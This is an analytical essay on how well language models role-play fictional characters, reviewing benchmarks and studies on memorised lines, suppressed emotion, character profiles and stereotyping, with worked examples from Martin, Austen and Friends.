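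The line works because Lysa thinks he means her. Littlefinger also keeps his real feelings from almost everyone, so a chatbot that answered a stranger's question about love with "Only Cat" would be playing him badly, even though the quotation is accurate. The line would only show which character is speaking, because nothing in the conversation gives him a reason to say it.

Models that recall text after fine-tuning often produce it in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues checked whether runs of more than 20 words that matched the book came from the excerpt the model was supposed to be writing. For GPT-4o, 39.9% came from elsewhere in the book, compared with 21.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1. One excerpt from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* turned up in response to 23 different summaries. The misplaced excerpts tended to be similar in meaning to the summary in the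 prompt. A model that recalls text this way could easily produce "Only Cat" whenever someone mentions love.

A model can score well for style on some tests by working a character's catchphrase into any answer. RoleLLM (2023), for example, chose its characters with a prompt that favoured those with catchphrases, and its role-playing prompt then listed the phrases. Elizabeth Bennet would make a harder test, because her wit runs throughout her dialogue and no single phrase captures it.

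A better test would consider when, how often and to whom the character says the line in the book. Repetition alone isn't a fault, since Mrs. Micawber repeats her vow in the novel. Judges could also score the reply with the catchphrase removed, to see whether anything else in it sounds like the character.

### Hiding the name

A character's name lets a model draw on whatever it has memorised about that character. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, removed this cue by anonymising the characters in two existing benchmarks. One of them, CharacterEval, uses a model trained for scoring to rate replies from 0 to 5 on qualities including how accurately they reflect the character's knowledge, behaviour and manner of speaking.

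Peng and Chen found that hiding the characters' names lowered performance. Their chart of the CharacterEval scores runs only from 2.1 to 3.3, so no measure dropped by more than 1.2 points. Adding personality information to the prompt, such as a Myers-Briggs type, improved the role-play. Descriptions that the models generated themselves, through questionnaires or interviews, were a workable substitute for fans' ratings.

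The original scores are still meaningful despite the drop, because users normally give the character's name, and a model trained on *David Copperfield* ought to play Mrs. Micawber better as a result. A test without names measures how well a model can act from a description, which matters more for obscure and invented characters. Removing the name may not completely remove the effect of memory, because a model can probably identify Harry Potter from a description of an orphaned wizard with a lightning-shaped scar.

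### Famous characters against invented ones

Jun and colleagues instead compared famous characters with invented ones, in a paper previously titled *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*. They chose 109 major characters from 34 well-known films, dramas and animated works, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise their fan wiki pages. To create 102 invented characters, they combined random attributes, discarded implausible combinations, and had another model write stories about the rest. Claude then summarised those stories in the same format, so both groups had profiles of about the same length and detail.

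Five open models played the characters in interviews, scored out of 5, and in scenes of 18 turns, scored out of 100. GPT-4o was the judge. These are the differences in average score:

| Model | Famous minus invented, interviews | Famous minus invented, scenes | Moral minus immoral, interviews | Moral minus immoral, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +0.07 | −2.8 | +0.35 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | +0.04 | −1.7 | +0.33 | +8.4 |
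| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.05 | −2.0 | +0.32 | +5.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.00 | −2.0 | +0.20 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.01 | −4.5 | +0.29 | +9.2 |

Fame made almost no difference in interviews. In scenes, all five models did slightly worse with famous characters, but the gap was statistically significant only for DeepSeek. Jun and colleagues suggest that a model's existing knowledge of a character may compete with the profile and the events of the scene. The gaps between moral and immoral characters were much larger and were significant for every model.

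The researchers also swapped personal details between paired famous and invented characters, leaving the rest of each profile unchanged. In the two models they tested, the swap changed scene scores by at most about a point. Interview scores fell by 0.11 to 0.18 for both famous and invented characters, perhaps because the new details did not fit the rest of the profile.

These results seem to conflict with Peng and Chen's, but the profiles may explain the difference. The profiles in Jun and colleagues' study contain around 150 facts, so the character's name adds little information. The judge also compares the performance with the profile, not the original work, so a model that remembered how a famous character talks would get little credit for anything the profile left out.

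The scenes were also new, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a model couldn't gain much by remembering the original dialogue, whereas CoSER's test rewards that kind of memory. A stricter test of voice would put Lysa in a situation Martin never wrote and have readers compare her lines with the way she speaks in the books.

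## Whether a model can show an emotion the character hides

Wang and colleagues argue that CoSER-70B portrays emotion better than competing models, using a scene in which Cersei Lannister barely speaks. In Martin's *A Dance with Dragons*, the religious authorities make the former queen walk naked through the capital while a crowd jeers and throws filth at her. According to the summary in *A Read of Ice and Fire*, she doesn't dare face a real trial, and her uncle Kevan has told her that the walk is the only safe way out. She has good reason to be furious and to hide it until she reaches the castle.

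This makes the scene a good test of suppressed emotion, which a character feels but keeps out of her speech. Wang and colleagues print the extracted conversation alongside performances by CoSER-70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all based on models from 2024. They conclude that CoSER-70B captures Cersei's suppressed anger while the other two resort to "a stereotypical portrayal of her arrogance and pride", but the transcripts support about half of this conclusion.

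### Four versions of the walk

| Version | Cersei's messages | Messages with speech | One of her thoughts | One of her spoken lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted original | 7 | 1 | "I hate you. I hate all of you." | "Yes, septa." |
| CoSER-70B | 7 | 0 | "I must not falter. I am a Lannister." | None |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 | "I refuse to let them see my weakness." | "I am a lioness. You will see me rise again." |
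| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (excerpt) | 5 | 5 | "When I am free, you will suffer beyond imagination." | "The only shame here is yours." |

In the original, Cersei slips, and one of the priestesses escorting her catches her and tells her to watch her feet. Cersei meekly answers "Yes, septa," but in her thoughts she tells herself that she is the most beautiful woman in Westeros, hates everyone around her, wonders where her brother Jaime is, resents not having been given sandals, and promises to have all their heads. Martin tells this chapter from her point of view, so these thoughts are probably closer to his text than the one Claude supplied for Sansa. The spoken line is a little less certain to be his, because although Wang and colleagues say that speech always comes from the book, their extraction prompt let Claude create dialogue for scenes with no explicit conversation.

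CoSER-70B's Cersei says nothing aloud, which fits the original well. But her thoughts contain almost no anger, and she never thinks of hating anyone or taking revenge. She tells herself ten times that she must not or will not do something, such as shiver, falter, run or show fear. Near the end she thinks of House Lannister and her children, and vows to rise again.

Claude's Cersei is the angriest of the three. She intends to remember every face in the crowd and make these people pay, which is close to the original's promise to have their heads. But she makes her threats aloud in all five messages, four times to the septa's face. Where the original longs for Jaime, she threatens that her children and brother "will end you". GPT-4o's Cersei is less vengeful and talks more like a motivational speaker, telling a septa, "Humility is a lesson the powerful teach to the weak," while the crowd pelts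 her with rotten vegetables.

CoSER-70B showed Cersei suppressing her anger but conveyed little of the anger itself, while Claude showed her openly angry. Wang and colleagues are right that the speeches by GPT-4o and Claude are stereotyped, and arrogance was also one of the easier traits to play in Moral RolePlay. But pride does belong in the scene, because in the chapter summary Cersei tells herself that she is a lioness and that her enemies will not break her pride. The thoughts CoSER-70B wrote for her are therefore faithful to part of the chapter, though they leave out the vanity, pettiness and hatred that distinguish her from any other brave woman in a terrible situation.

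### The lioness in the prompt

The prompt gave Cersei's motivation as "I must endure this. I am a lioness. They cannot break me," and all three models took much of their material from it. CoSER-70B has her think that she is "a lioness of Lannister" and that she must endure. GPT-4o and Claude have her say "I am a lioness" aloud, and Claude also has her ask the septa, "You think this will break me?"

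The prompt template puts the motivation under the heading "Your Inner Thoughts", so GPT-4o and Claude turned text labelled as private into speech. Their prompts also included two examples of the format that CoSER-70B's prompt lacked: a thought about being terrified but having to appear strong, and a character who "watches silently, trying to control her fear and anger". Even with this extra help, the general models didn't keep Cersei quiet, although the example about appearing strong may have encouraged them to make her defiant.

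CoSER-70B's silence as Cersei could come from its training on novels, which taught the CoSER models to give short answers, rather than from an understanding of the character. But when it played Lysa Arryn, whom the prompt described as increasingly unstable and dangerous, it had her shriek at Sansa. The model can apparently distinguish an outburst from a moment of restraint, at least when the prompt makes the difference as clear as it did in these two scenes.

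Two scenes are very little evidence, and Wang and colleagues chose both to illustrate their model's strengths. They print one performance per model, so a reader can't tell how often GPT-4o would keep Cersei silent over repeated attempts. A proper test would need many scenes in which the author shows a feeling that the character hides, mixed with scenes in which characters express their feelings openly.

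### Thought, action and speech

Many role-playing systems produce only speech. If such a model has to reply on every turn, it can't keep Cersei silent and can show her hatred only by having her talk about it. Wang and colleagues avoid this by letting a message consist of thoughts and actions alone. Square brackets mark the hidden thoughts, and round brackets mark the actions, which the other characters can see.

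With this format, a model can show that a character is hiding an emotion by writing a thought that differs from the speech and action in the same message. In the original scene, the queen thinks "I hate you", says "Yes, septa", and struggles to her feet. The septa's next message depends only on the speech and the action, so she can respond as if the queen has given in.

The format works only if the model puts each kind of content in the right part, and GPT-4o often didn't. Its Cersei reminds herself of her resilience, her children and her house inside the round brackets, which are meant for what the septas and the crowd could perceive. Even the example in the prompt is ambiguous, since "trying to control her fear and anger" describes an effort that an onlooker might not notice.

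CoSER-70B may also have learned a formula for concealment from its training data. Claude extracted the scenes under instructions to begin every message with a thought, such as "I feel fear and anger, but I cannot show it." The thought Claude wrote for Sansa in the original Moon Door scene follows the same pattern: she is trembling but must defend herself. Several thoughts in CoSER-70B's version of the scene do too. Sansa is terrified but must remain calm, and a moment later she thinks, "The pain is excruciating, but I can't show weakness now," although nothing in the scene has hurt her. Cersei finds the cold biting but will not shiver.

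If CoSER-70B's restraint comes from this, the model learned it only partly from novelists, and partly from a sentence that the researchers wrote and Claude imitated. The restraint could still be useful, but the case that authentic dialogue teaches a model to hide feelings would be weaker.

A bracketed thought like "I feel fear and anger, but I cannot show it" also hides the feeling only from other characters, such as the septa, and states it outright to the reader. Novelists often let the reader infer a hidden feeling from what a character does, or from a reply that is a little too polite. A model that explains every hidden feeling in brackets hasn't shown that it can write this kind of subtext.

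### What inner thoughts add to the score

To measure the value of inner thoughts, Wang and colleagues trained versions of both CoSER models on the same dialogue with the thoughts removed. They then tested every model with and without an instruction to write thoughts. These are the average scores on CoSER's test:

| Model | Writes thoughts during the test | Writes no thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 55.49 | 53.12 |
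| 70B, trained without thoughts | 56.04 | 55.34 |
| CoSER-70B | 59.06 | 57.32 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 52.99 | 51.97 |
| 8B, trained without thoughts | 54.25 | 54.38 |
| CoSER-8B | 56.45 | 54.65 |

In the standard test, removing the thoughts from training lowered the 70B model's score by 3.0 points, leaving it only half a point above the LLaMA model it was built on. Taken at face value, this means most of CoSER-70B's improvement depended on the thoughts, many of which Claude wrote, and not on the novelists' dialogue alone.

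That comparison is a bit unfair, because the test required the model trained without thoughts to write them, whereas CoSER-70B had been trained on both kinds of message. When none of the models wrote thoughts, training on dialogue alone raised the 70B model's score by 2.2 points, and training on dialogue with thoughts raised it by 4.2. For the 8B model, the gains were almost the same, at 2.4 and 2.7. Training on the authors' dialogue therefore helps by itself, and adding thoughts has a further benefit that is clear for the 70B model but doubtful for the 8B model.

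The thoughts mattered more for the small model's decisions. On LifeChoice, CoSER-8B picked the character's actual choice 69.5% of the time, while the version trained without thoughts did so 59.9% of the time, slightly below the original LLaMA model. The 70B model did equally well with or without them.

None of this shows that the thoughts help a model conceal emotion. The 70B model's scores fell by about 3 points on all four test dimensions, so the benefit of the thoughts was general. The judge also doesn't receive the thoughts, so it couldn't determine whether CoSER-70B's silent Cersei was angry, frightened or tired.

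Claude inferred many of the characters' thoughts in CoSER, so thoughts taken only from chapters told from a character's point of view might be better training material. There would be far fewer of them, though.

### Matching the emotion of each line

Feng and colleagues built their benchmark, *EmoCharacter*, from scripts of the sitcom *Friends*. Annotators in earlier research had labeled each line as neutral or as one of six emotions (joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and sadness). The model plays one of the six main characters, reads the conversation so far, and produces the character's next line and the emotion that goes with it. One task uses three-line exchanges, and the other uses longer conversations averaging about seven lines. Because the order of a model's output can affect what it writes, Feng and colleagues tried asking for the emotion first, the line first, or both together,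 and reported each model's best result.

They use six metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Emotional consistency | How well the model's emotions match the character's, with partial credit for similar ones |
| Lower bound | The same match without partial credit |
| Upper bound | The same match with full credit for any emotion in the right group (positive, neutral or negative) |
| Relative consistency | Where the consistency score falls between the two bounds |
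| Distribution divergence | How far the character's shifts from one emotion to the next differ from those in the show |
| Character divergence | Whether the characters differ from each other more or less than they do in the show |

The first three are F1 scores from 0 to 1, which reward a model for finding each emotion when it occurs and penalise it for naming that emotion when it doesn't. To give partial credit, Feng and colleagues place the emotions in a space with three dimensions (pleasantness, arousal and dominance) and calculate the similarity between the true emotion $E_i$ and the model's emotion $E_j$ from the distance between them:

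$$\text{ES}(E_i, E_j) = \frac{e^{-2\lVert E_i - E_j \rVert}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-2\lVert E_i - E_k \rVert}}$$

If the character is angry, for example, a model gets a credit of 0.42 for answering "disgust", 0.15 for "neutral", and 0.05 for "joy".

Feng and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model played the characters with a prompt based on RoleLLM or ChatHaruhi, containing a short description of the character, and also continued the dialogue with no information about who was speaking. These are the consistency scores for the three-line exchanges:

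| Model | No role | RoleLLM prompt | ChatHaruhi prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.484 | 0.422 | 0.423 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.439 | 0.397 | 0.399 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.420 | 0.404 | 0.407 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.427 | 0.356 | 0.417 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.423 | 0.408 | 0.414 |
| Doubao-character | 0.430 | 0.409 | 0.406 |
| WestLake 7B | 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.429 |

Telling a model which character it was playing made the emotions in its replies less accurate in every case. The same was true in longer conversations for the six models with usable results. Three graduate students who compared GPT-3.5's replies with the original lines also preferred the emotions in the replies written without an assigned role.

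More capable models didn't reliably do better. Llama 3 70B scored below its 8B version with the RoleLLM prompt, and WestLake, a small model specialised for role-play, scored highest with either prompt. The pattern of emotional shifts also usually moved further from the show's. Feng and colleagues name Doubao as the exception, but both Llama models also moved closer to the show's pattern in the short exchanges with the ChatHaruhi prompt.

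The RoleLLM prompt brought GPT-3.5's lines closer in meaning to the originals, even as the emotions they expressed became less accurate. Their average similarity rose from 0.208 to 0.230 with the prompt, and to 0.289 when Feng and colleagues also supplied the correct emotion. This last gain suggests that part of the model's difficulty was in identifying what the character felt.

A role might do harm by exaggerating the character, much as a caricature does. Judging by the character divergence scores, most models made the six friends too similar without roles, but usually made them more different than they are in the show when given roles. A prompt that describes Joey as affable and optimistic could lead the model to make him cheerful even when he is upset. When GPT-3.5 played Joey, it mostly shifted him to neutral, joy or surprise and rarely to a negative emotion. Feng and colleagues suspect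 that the cause is either the flattering descriptions or the preference tuning that makes assistants agreeable, but their experiments can't separate the two.

Training on real dialogue helped. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 40% of the short exchanges, with their emotion labels, its consistency score rose from 0.408 to between 0.454 and 0.499, depending on the order of the output. Even the lowest of these is above GPT-4o's score with the same role prompt. However, the training data came from the same show and characters as the test, and the model again made the six friends too similar to each other. It seems to have learned how people in *Friends* usually react better than how Joey reacts, much as CoSER-8B learned to write like a novelist without learning to sound like Heathcliff.

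Including up to three earlier rounds of the original conversation in the prompt had a smaller effect, raising GPT-3.5's score from 0.410 to 0.445 with the RoleLLM prompt and from 0.375 to 0.418 with the ChatHaruhi prompt.

### One label for two feelings

These metrics can't detect a hidden feeling, because each line has only one emotion label. Feng and colleagues gave the models a description of Chandler as someone who uses humour as a shield against his emotions and insecurities. When he makes a joke because he is frightened, the annotator must label the line as either joy or fear.

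Suppose Cersei's "Yes, septa" were in the dataset with the label "anger". A model that reported anger would get full credit whether it wrote the same words or had her threaten the septa, because the consistency score compares only the labels. If the annotator had chosen "neutral" instead, a model that correctly identified her anger would lose credit. About 45% of the lines in the shorter exchanges are labeled "neutral", and some of them may well hide an emotion.

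A test of concealment would need at least two labels per line, one for what the character feels and one for what the other characters could tell. A model would score well only if it got both right. CoSER's format already separates a character's thoughts from what others can observe, as such a test would require, but its judge would have to see the thoughts.

### Reconstructing a character's thoughts

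To hide a feeling, a model must first work out what the feeling is. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this step in *Guess What I am Thinking* with ROLETHINK, a benchmark based on Martin's series. They had GPT-4o find passages in which a character thinks to herself, checked them by hand, and masked the thoughts. A model then received the character's profile and about 5,000 tokens of the preceding story, and had to supply the missing thought. This "gold" set has 405 thoughts by 22 characters, including Cersei.

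A separate "silver" set covers 211 moments when the book doesn't state the character's thoughts. GPT-4o wrote reference thoughts for these moments based on analyses from fan websites. These thoughts are written in a very different style. In one, Tyrion Lannister stands before his father with a crossbow and explains his childhood, his lost love and his reasons for pulling the trigger in seven orderly paragraphs.

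Five annotators rated the models' thoughts from 1 to 5, where 3 meant a thought contained most elements of the reference and 4 meant it contained all of them. Given only a short Wikipedia biography, GPT-4o scored 2.4 on the gold set and 3.6 on the silver set. The best method, which Xu and colleagues call MIRROR, has the model recall relevant events from earlier chapters, predict how other people would react, and condense this into a thought. It raised GPT-4o's scores to 3.0 and 4.2, while Claude 3.5 reached 3.2 and 4.4.

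Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between the sets to the difficulty of reproducing an exact thought. The silver references may also be easier for a model to match because another model wrote them. The gold set isn't entirely reliable. One of its two printed examples is a thought by Stannis Baratheon, who isn't on the paper's list of characters and never has a chapter from his point of view in the novels.

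Three literary experts read 100 of the thoughts produced by each method and found them more logically connected than the originals but less emotionally complex. They also found that the models conveyed explicit emotions such as anger and fear better than implicit ones such as suppressed guilt or conflicted loyalty. The paper gives no numbers for this, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. But the finding matches the Cersei scene, in which each model gave her one consistent attitude and lost the mixture of vanity, hatred and longing.

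Xu and colleagues also had models write a thought before answering multiple-choice questions about characters. On LifeChoice, this raised Claude 3.5's accuracy from 58.1% to 61.2% with a simple prompt and to 64.4% with MIRROR. The simple prompt raised all five models' accuracy by 3.05 to 3.15 points. Such uniform gains are surprising for such different systems, so the exact size of the benefit may not be reliable.

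### Emotions drawn on a face

Unlike books, visual novels (games told through text and character portraits) pair each line with a drawn expression, so a character's face can show a feeling that her words leave out. *Evaluation of Emotion-Conditioned Response Generation for Role-Playing Agents Using Large Language Models* (Muraji, Rzepka and Itoh, early 2026) uses these expressions to study one character from a commercial Japanese game. It sorts her portraits into 14 expressions, including "holding back tears", "crying hard" and "serious, expressionless, unsociable".

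They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to write her lines from the preceding ten lines of the script, either alone or together with an expression. They tried the true expressions, random ones, and ones that an unmodified Qwen3-32B had guessed from the script. Volunteers who had finished the game then rated how well the lines in 100 situations suited the character, from 1 to 7.

| Source of the line | Overall rating |
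|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning | 1.83 |
| Fine-tuned, script only | 4.23 |
| Fine-tuned, true expressions | 4.24 |
| Fine-tuned, guessed expressions | 4.42 |
| Fine-tuned, random expressions | 4.18 |
| Original game | 5.85 |

Training on the character's real lines changed the results greatly, but adding her true expressions barely changed them further. Adding guessed expressions worked slightly better than adding the true ones, although the guesses matched the true expressions only 17% of the time. The order of the four fine-tuned versions could easily change in another experiment, because the differences were small and only one character was tested.

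Training on true expressions did help the model write lines that fit a face. When annotators judged whether the face suited the new line, they gave this model 5.20 and the one trained on guesses 4.54. But the better fit didn't make the character sound more like herself.

The artist drew the character as sad 920 times and angry 364 times, but Qwen guessed these emotions only 182 and 16 times. It chose the serious, expressionless face 1,258 times, nearly twice as often as the artist did. Some of the difference is in how the labels are worded, since Qwen also overused "displeased, frown". Still, it apparently missed a lot of emotion that the artist showed on her face but the writer left out of the script. Muraji and colleagues don't report ratings for each expression, so we can't tell from the study how well the model wrote lines for a girl holding back tears.

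### Training a model to reason in character

Other researchers try to improve the reasoning that comes before a character's line. In *CogDual* (2025), the model takes the character's position and analyses the surroundings, then the other characters' behaviour, emotions and intentions, and then the character's own memories and current emotions. It then writes the character's thought, action and speech. The researchers train the model with reinforcement learning.

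*Thinking in Character* (2025) addresses the style of a model's reasoning. An ordinary reasoning model might analyse Heathcliff's grief as a consultant would, then have him speak the same way. Its method calls for first-person thoughts in language that suits the character, such as a hesitant tone or particular slang, and for deeper reflection in serious scenes than in light-hearted ones. *Character-R1* uses reinforcement learning with rewards designed for role-play, and adjusts them with statistics from groups of roles, presumably so that characters who are easy to play don't dominate the training.

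Reasoning of this kind should help a model notice that Cersei is angry, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep the anger out of her speech. The template in *Thinking in Character* has the character begin with "First, I feel", which is useful for identifying an emotion. But GPT-4o and Claude had already been told what Cersei was thinking, and they still had her say it. To teach restraint, the training would have to penalise lines that reveal what the character means to hide.

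### Saying something that only some people understand

A hidden emotion in fiction has two audiences. The septa should believe that Cersei has submitted, while the reader should see that she hasn't. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested whether models can communicate in this selective way, using games and stories without established characters. Their rule for success in the games is that the set of players who understand the message, $S$, must be exactly the intended audience, $\mathcal{A}$:

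$$S = \mathcal{A}$$

In a game modelled on *Dixit*, one player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other three players find the picture, so a clue can fail by being too obscure or too obvious. GPT-5's clues were too obvious 75% of the time and too obscure only 1% of the time. For a picture of a many-headed dragon, its clue was "Too many heads of department". Claude Sonnet 4.5's clues were too obvious 74% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59%. The much smaller Gemma 3 27B did best, with clues that were too obvious 52% of the time.

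The other players were also language models, so a clue that looks obvious in this game might have puzzled a person. But when the models misjudged how subtle to be, they were nearly always too explicit, as GPT-4o and Claude were in their speeches for Cersei.

When the strongest models knew that they shared a set of stories with one other player, their share of obvious clues fell by 30% to 50%. They were bad at working out that another player knew the same stories. GPT-5 based 93% of its clues on the stories when it had been told about the shared knowledge, but only 20% when it hadn't. The hardest task was to write a story whose hidden meaning only some readers would understand, and the best model succeeded 22% of the time.

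These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be subtler. The result about shared stories suggests an approach developers could already try, which is to state in a prompt for Cersei what the septa knows, what the reader knows, and which of them should notice her anger. A prompt that only describes the anger leaves the model to decide who notices it.

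## Whether stereotype comes from the model, the profile or the prompt

GPT-4o and Claude wrote speeches in which Cersei calls herself a lioness, but they took the word from their prompt, so the stereotype didn't come entirely from the models. A portrayal can narrow to one trait because the profile overstates that trait, the model has habits that carry over to every role, or the instructions encourage a certain kind of acting. Developers need to know the cause because rewriting a profile takes minutes, while retraining a model may take weeks.

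### A whole book's traits in one scene

A character profile summarises hundreds of pages, but a scene may cover only a few minutes. Any profile of Mr. Darcy will include his pride, but probably not when he shows it. If the word "proud" is in the model's instructions before every reply, the model may well make him sound proud in all of them.

Elizabeth Bennet's visit to Pemberley shows the problem. She is touring Darcy's house with her aunt and uncle, the Gardiners, when he comes home early and finds her there. A few months before, she refused his proposal and told him he hadn't behaved like a gentleman. Here is how a trait list for the whole novel might look after rewriting for this scene:

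| Trait in the profile | The trait in this scene |
|---|---|
| Proud | He has taken her criticism to heart and wants her to see that he can be civil |
| Looks down on her family's connections | He is surprised to learn who the Gardiners are, but stays to talk and invites Mr. Gardiner to fish |
| Reserved | He is embarrassed and keeps asking the same questions about her journey |
| Self-possessed | He has lost his usual composure |

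A model with only the left column could easily have Darcy snub the Gardiners, which is what Elizabeth half expects him to do.

The mismatch also affects training. If a dataset attaches the same profile to every scene, a model learns from the Pemberley conversation that "proud" has little to do with what Darcy says. Developers can repair such data by limiting each profile to the traits the scene shows. They can also train the model to explain which trait each sentence expresses, so that it connects the fishing invitation with Darcy's new civility. Mismatched data should make a model ignore the word "proud", however. Exaggerated pride seems more likely in a general model that treats the profile as a list of traits to demonstrate.

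The best evidence against ordinary profiles comes from experiments that changed only the description of the character. Peng and Shang found that a prose profile worsened predictions of how the main characters in *A Game of Thrones* behave, while the same profile written as conditional rules improved the predictions. Feng and colleagues found that describing the six friends made the emotions in every model's replies less accurate.

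Rewriting a profile for the scene requires knowing how the character behaves in it. Austen shows how Darcy behaves at Pemberley, but in a chat the model has to decide which traits matter, and a model with a stereotyped idea of Darcy will probably choose pride. A rewritten profile can also give too much away, since if it mentions the fishing invitation, the model only has to put the invitation into words.

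The profile also can't be the cause when a model drops traits that are clearly in it. The prompt for Maeve described a manipulative queen, but Claude played her with what Yi and colleagues call "simple aggression".

### The right character at the wrong time

Darcy behaves differently at Pemberley than at the first ball, partly because he has changed. *ArcANE* tests whether models can portray such changes. Song and colleagues had a language model trace particular changes in each character, such as Harry Potter's shift from punishing wrongdoers to forgiving them. The model divided each change into phases and tied these to events in the book. It then wrote situations that call for a different response in each phase, with a reference action and thought for each.

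Some situations come from the book, some are new events in the same fictional world, and some move the character to another era. The full dataset has 4,854 situations for 87 characters in 19 works. The main test uses 25 characters from *Harry Potter*, *Anna Karenina*, *Don Quixote*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and Benjamin Franklin's autobiography. Human annotators approved 205 of the 223 developments they checked for these five works.

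Song and colleagues gave each model six kinds of background, including summaries of recent chapters and passages retrieved from the book. An LLM judge compared the responses with the references and scored them from 1 to 100. It scored the actions and reasoning in each phase, and whether a character's responses changed in the right direction between phases.

| Model | Name and chapter only | Best other background | Development so far |
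|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.4 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.9 | 56.1 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.7 | 47.4 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.2 | 40.9 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned on ArcANE | 49.9 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned on ArcANE | 43.0 | 48.5 | 56.9 |

The description of the character's development beat the next-best background by 2.2 to 8.4 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it added only half a point in scenes from the book, where the retrieved passages already contained the necessary information. It added 5.2 points in new situations and 7.7 in other eras. The gains outside the book's scenes matter most for chatbots, because their conversations rarely follow the book.

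Song and colleagues cut the description to about a fortieth of its length, leaving only the name of each development and the current phase. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3 32B still scored within 2.6 points of their results with the full version. When the researchers replaced the character's development with that of another character from the same book, Qwen3 32B did no better than with no background, so the format alone doesn't explain the gain.

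But the same automated process produced both the descriptions and the reference answers, so a model given a description had already seen a sample of the interpretation it was judged against. Neither control used a description of the right character at the wrong point in the story, which would be the closest equivalent of a fixed profile. The results show that models benefit from knowing how far a character has developed, but they do not show how much of the models' stereotyping comes from profiles that omit this.

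The training method used for the last two models in the table addresses stereotypes more directly. After ordinary fine-tuning, Song and colleagues trained the models to prefer the response from the right phase over one from a neighbouring phase. For Don Quixote near the end of his story, both responses keep his chivalrous manner, but only the right one has him soften the knightly pose and turn towards his family. A stereotype of Don Quixote would fit either response, so the model can't learn to choose between them by relying on it. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this extra step made the 32B model better in new situations but worse in scenes from the book.

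Song and colleagues also tested both CoSER models. In new situations, inside and outside the fictional world, the models performed at least as well with the description of the character's development as with any other background. Training on authentic dialogue had not made this information harmful, or redundant enough to lower their performance.

### What a model does without the profile

Zhang and colleagues designed *ANIMASK* to separate the profile's influence from the model's own habits. They assume that the probability of an action $a$ depends on two factors:

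$$P(a) \propto F(a) \times R(a)$$

Here $F(a)$ is how well the action suits the profile at that point in the story, and $R(a)$ is how readily the model produces it regardless of the profile. Suppose refusing an order suits a character three times as well as obeying it, but the model produces obedience four times as readily as refusal regardless of the profile. The character then refuses with probability 3/(3 + 4), or 43%, even though the profile favours refusal.

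The experiment estimates the model's share by removing the profile at each decision. The character keeps a name, a location and memories of events, and the sentence "You are a character in this story" replaces everything else. In one story, the lady of a manor orders a restorer named Caspar to separate from his companion Nell. When GPT-5.5 had Caspar's profile, it had him refuse and insist that they stay together. Without the profile, it had him walk towards the room the lady had pointed to while looking for a way out.

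An LLM judge placed each action on a five-step scale of forcefulness: yielding, holding back, pressing on, openly opposing, and crossing a line by means such as threats, theft or deception. It also decided which steps would suit the profile. These are the results for 2,824 decisions by characters who had shown in interviews that they still knew who they were:

| Model | Action without the profile already suited it | Profile changed the action to one that suited it | Average change in forcefulness |
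|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 17% | +0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 16% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81% | 7% | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74% | 18% | +0.14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72% | 16% | +0.14 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 74% | 16% | +0.23 |

Five of the six models are very similar, and only Gemini differs. In about three-quarters of decisions, the model would have done something suitable without the character's personality profile, so the profile may contribute little to a high fidelity score. However, these figures probably understate the profile's influence, because Zhang and colleagues removed it for only one decision at a time. The earlier events still reflected the character's personality, and the model could infer a good deal from them.

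Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is the cautious partner. Without the profile, its action was less forceful than the profile required in about one decision in six, and more forceful in one in ten. The results with the profile in place are less one-sided. The last column below is the remainder after the other outcomes:

| Action that best suits the profile | Share of decisions | Character did it | Character was less forceful | Character was more forceful |
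|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold back | 6.8% | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Press on | 52.9% | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Openly oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross a line | 17.5% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Crossing a line is the most forceful step on the scale, so any character who should have crossed one and didn't is counted as too cautious. Characters who should have yielded failed to yield even more often than these characters failed to cross a line. Over all decisions, characters were too forceful about 10% of the time and not forceful enough about 7% of the time, although the judge sometimes accepted a neighbouring step as suitable too. The models seem to pull characters towards the middle of the scale, making meek characters a little firmer and ruthless ones a little milder.

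This is nearly the opposite of caricature, which exaggerates what sets a character apart. The stories also became more alike. All but one of the 40 originals resolve their central conflict, but only 7 of the 240 versions played by models ended with a goal achieved. In one original, a secretary accepts an offer that would save her cousin, and two years later she is engaged to the man who made it. In all six models' versions, she neither accepts nor refuses.

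Some of this standstill may come from the simulation, because nobody in *ANIMASK* directs the plot toward a planned ending as an author would. Human actors improvising without a director might also leave matters unsettled. The stories progressed even less when GPT-5.5 played them without profiles, so the profiles at least helped move them forward.

The models also didn't know the characters in these stories, because the sources were unpublished scripts and magazine fiction from 2026. A model playing Darcy may have the same mild habits but also already think of him as proud. Its Darcy would then talk proudly but do nothing very remarkable, which may be closer to what users complain about than exaggeration or blandness alone.

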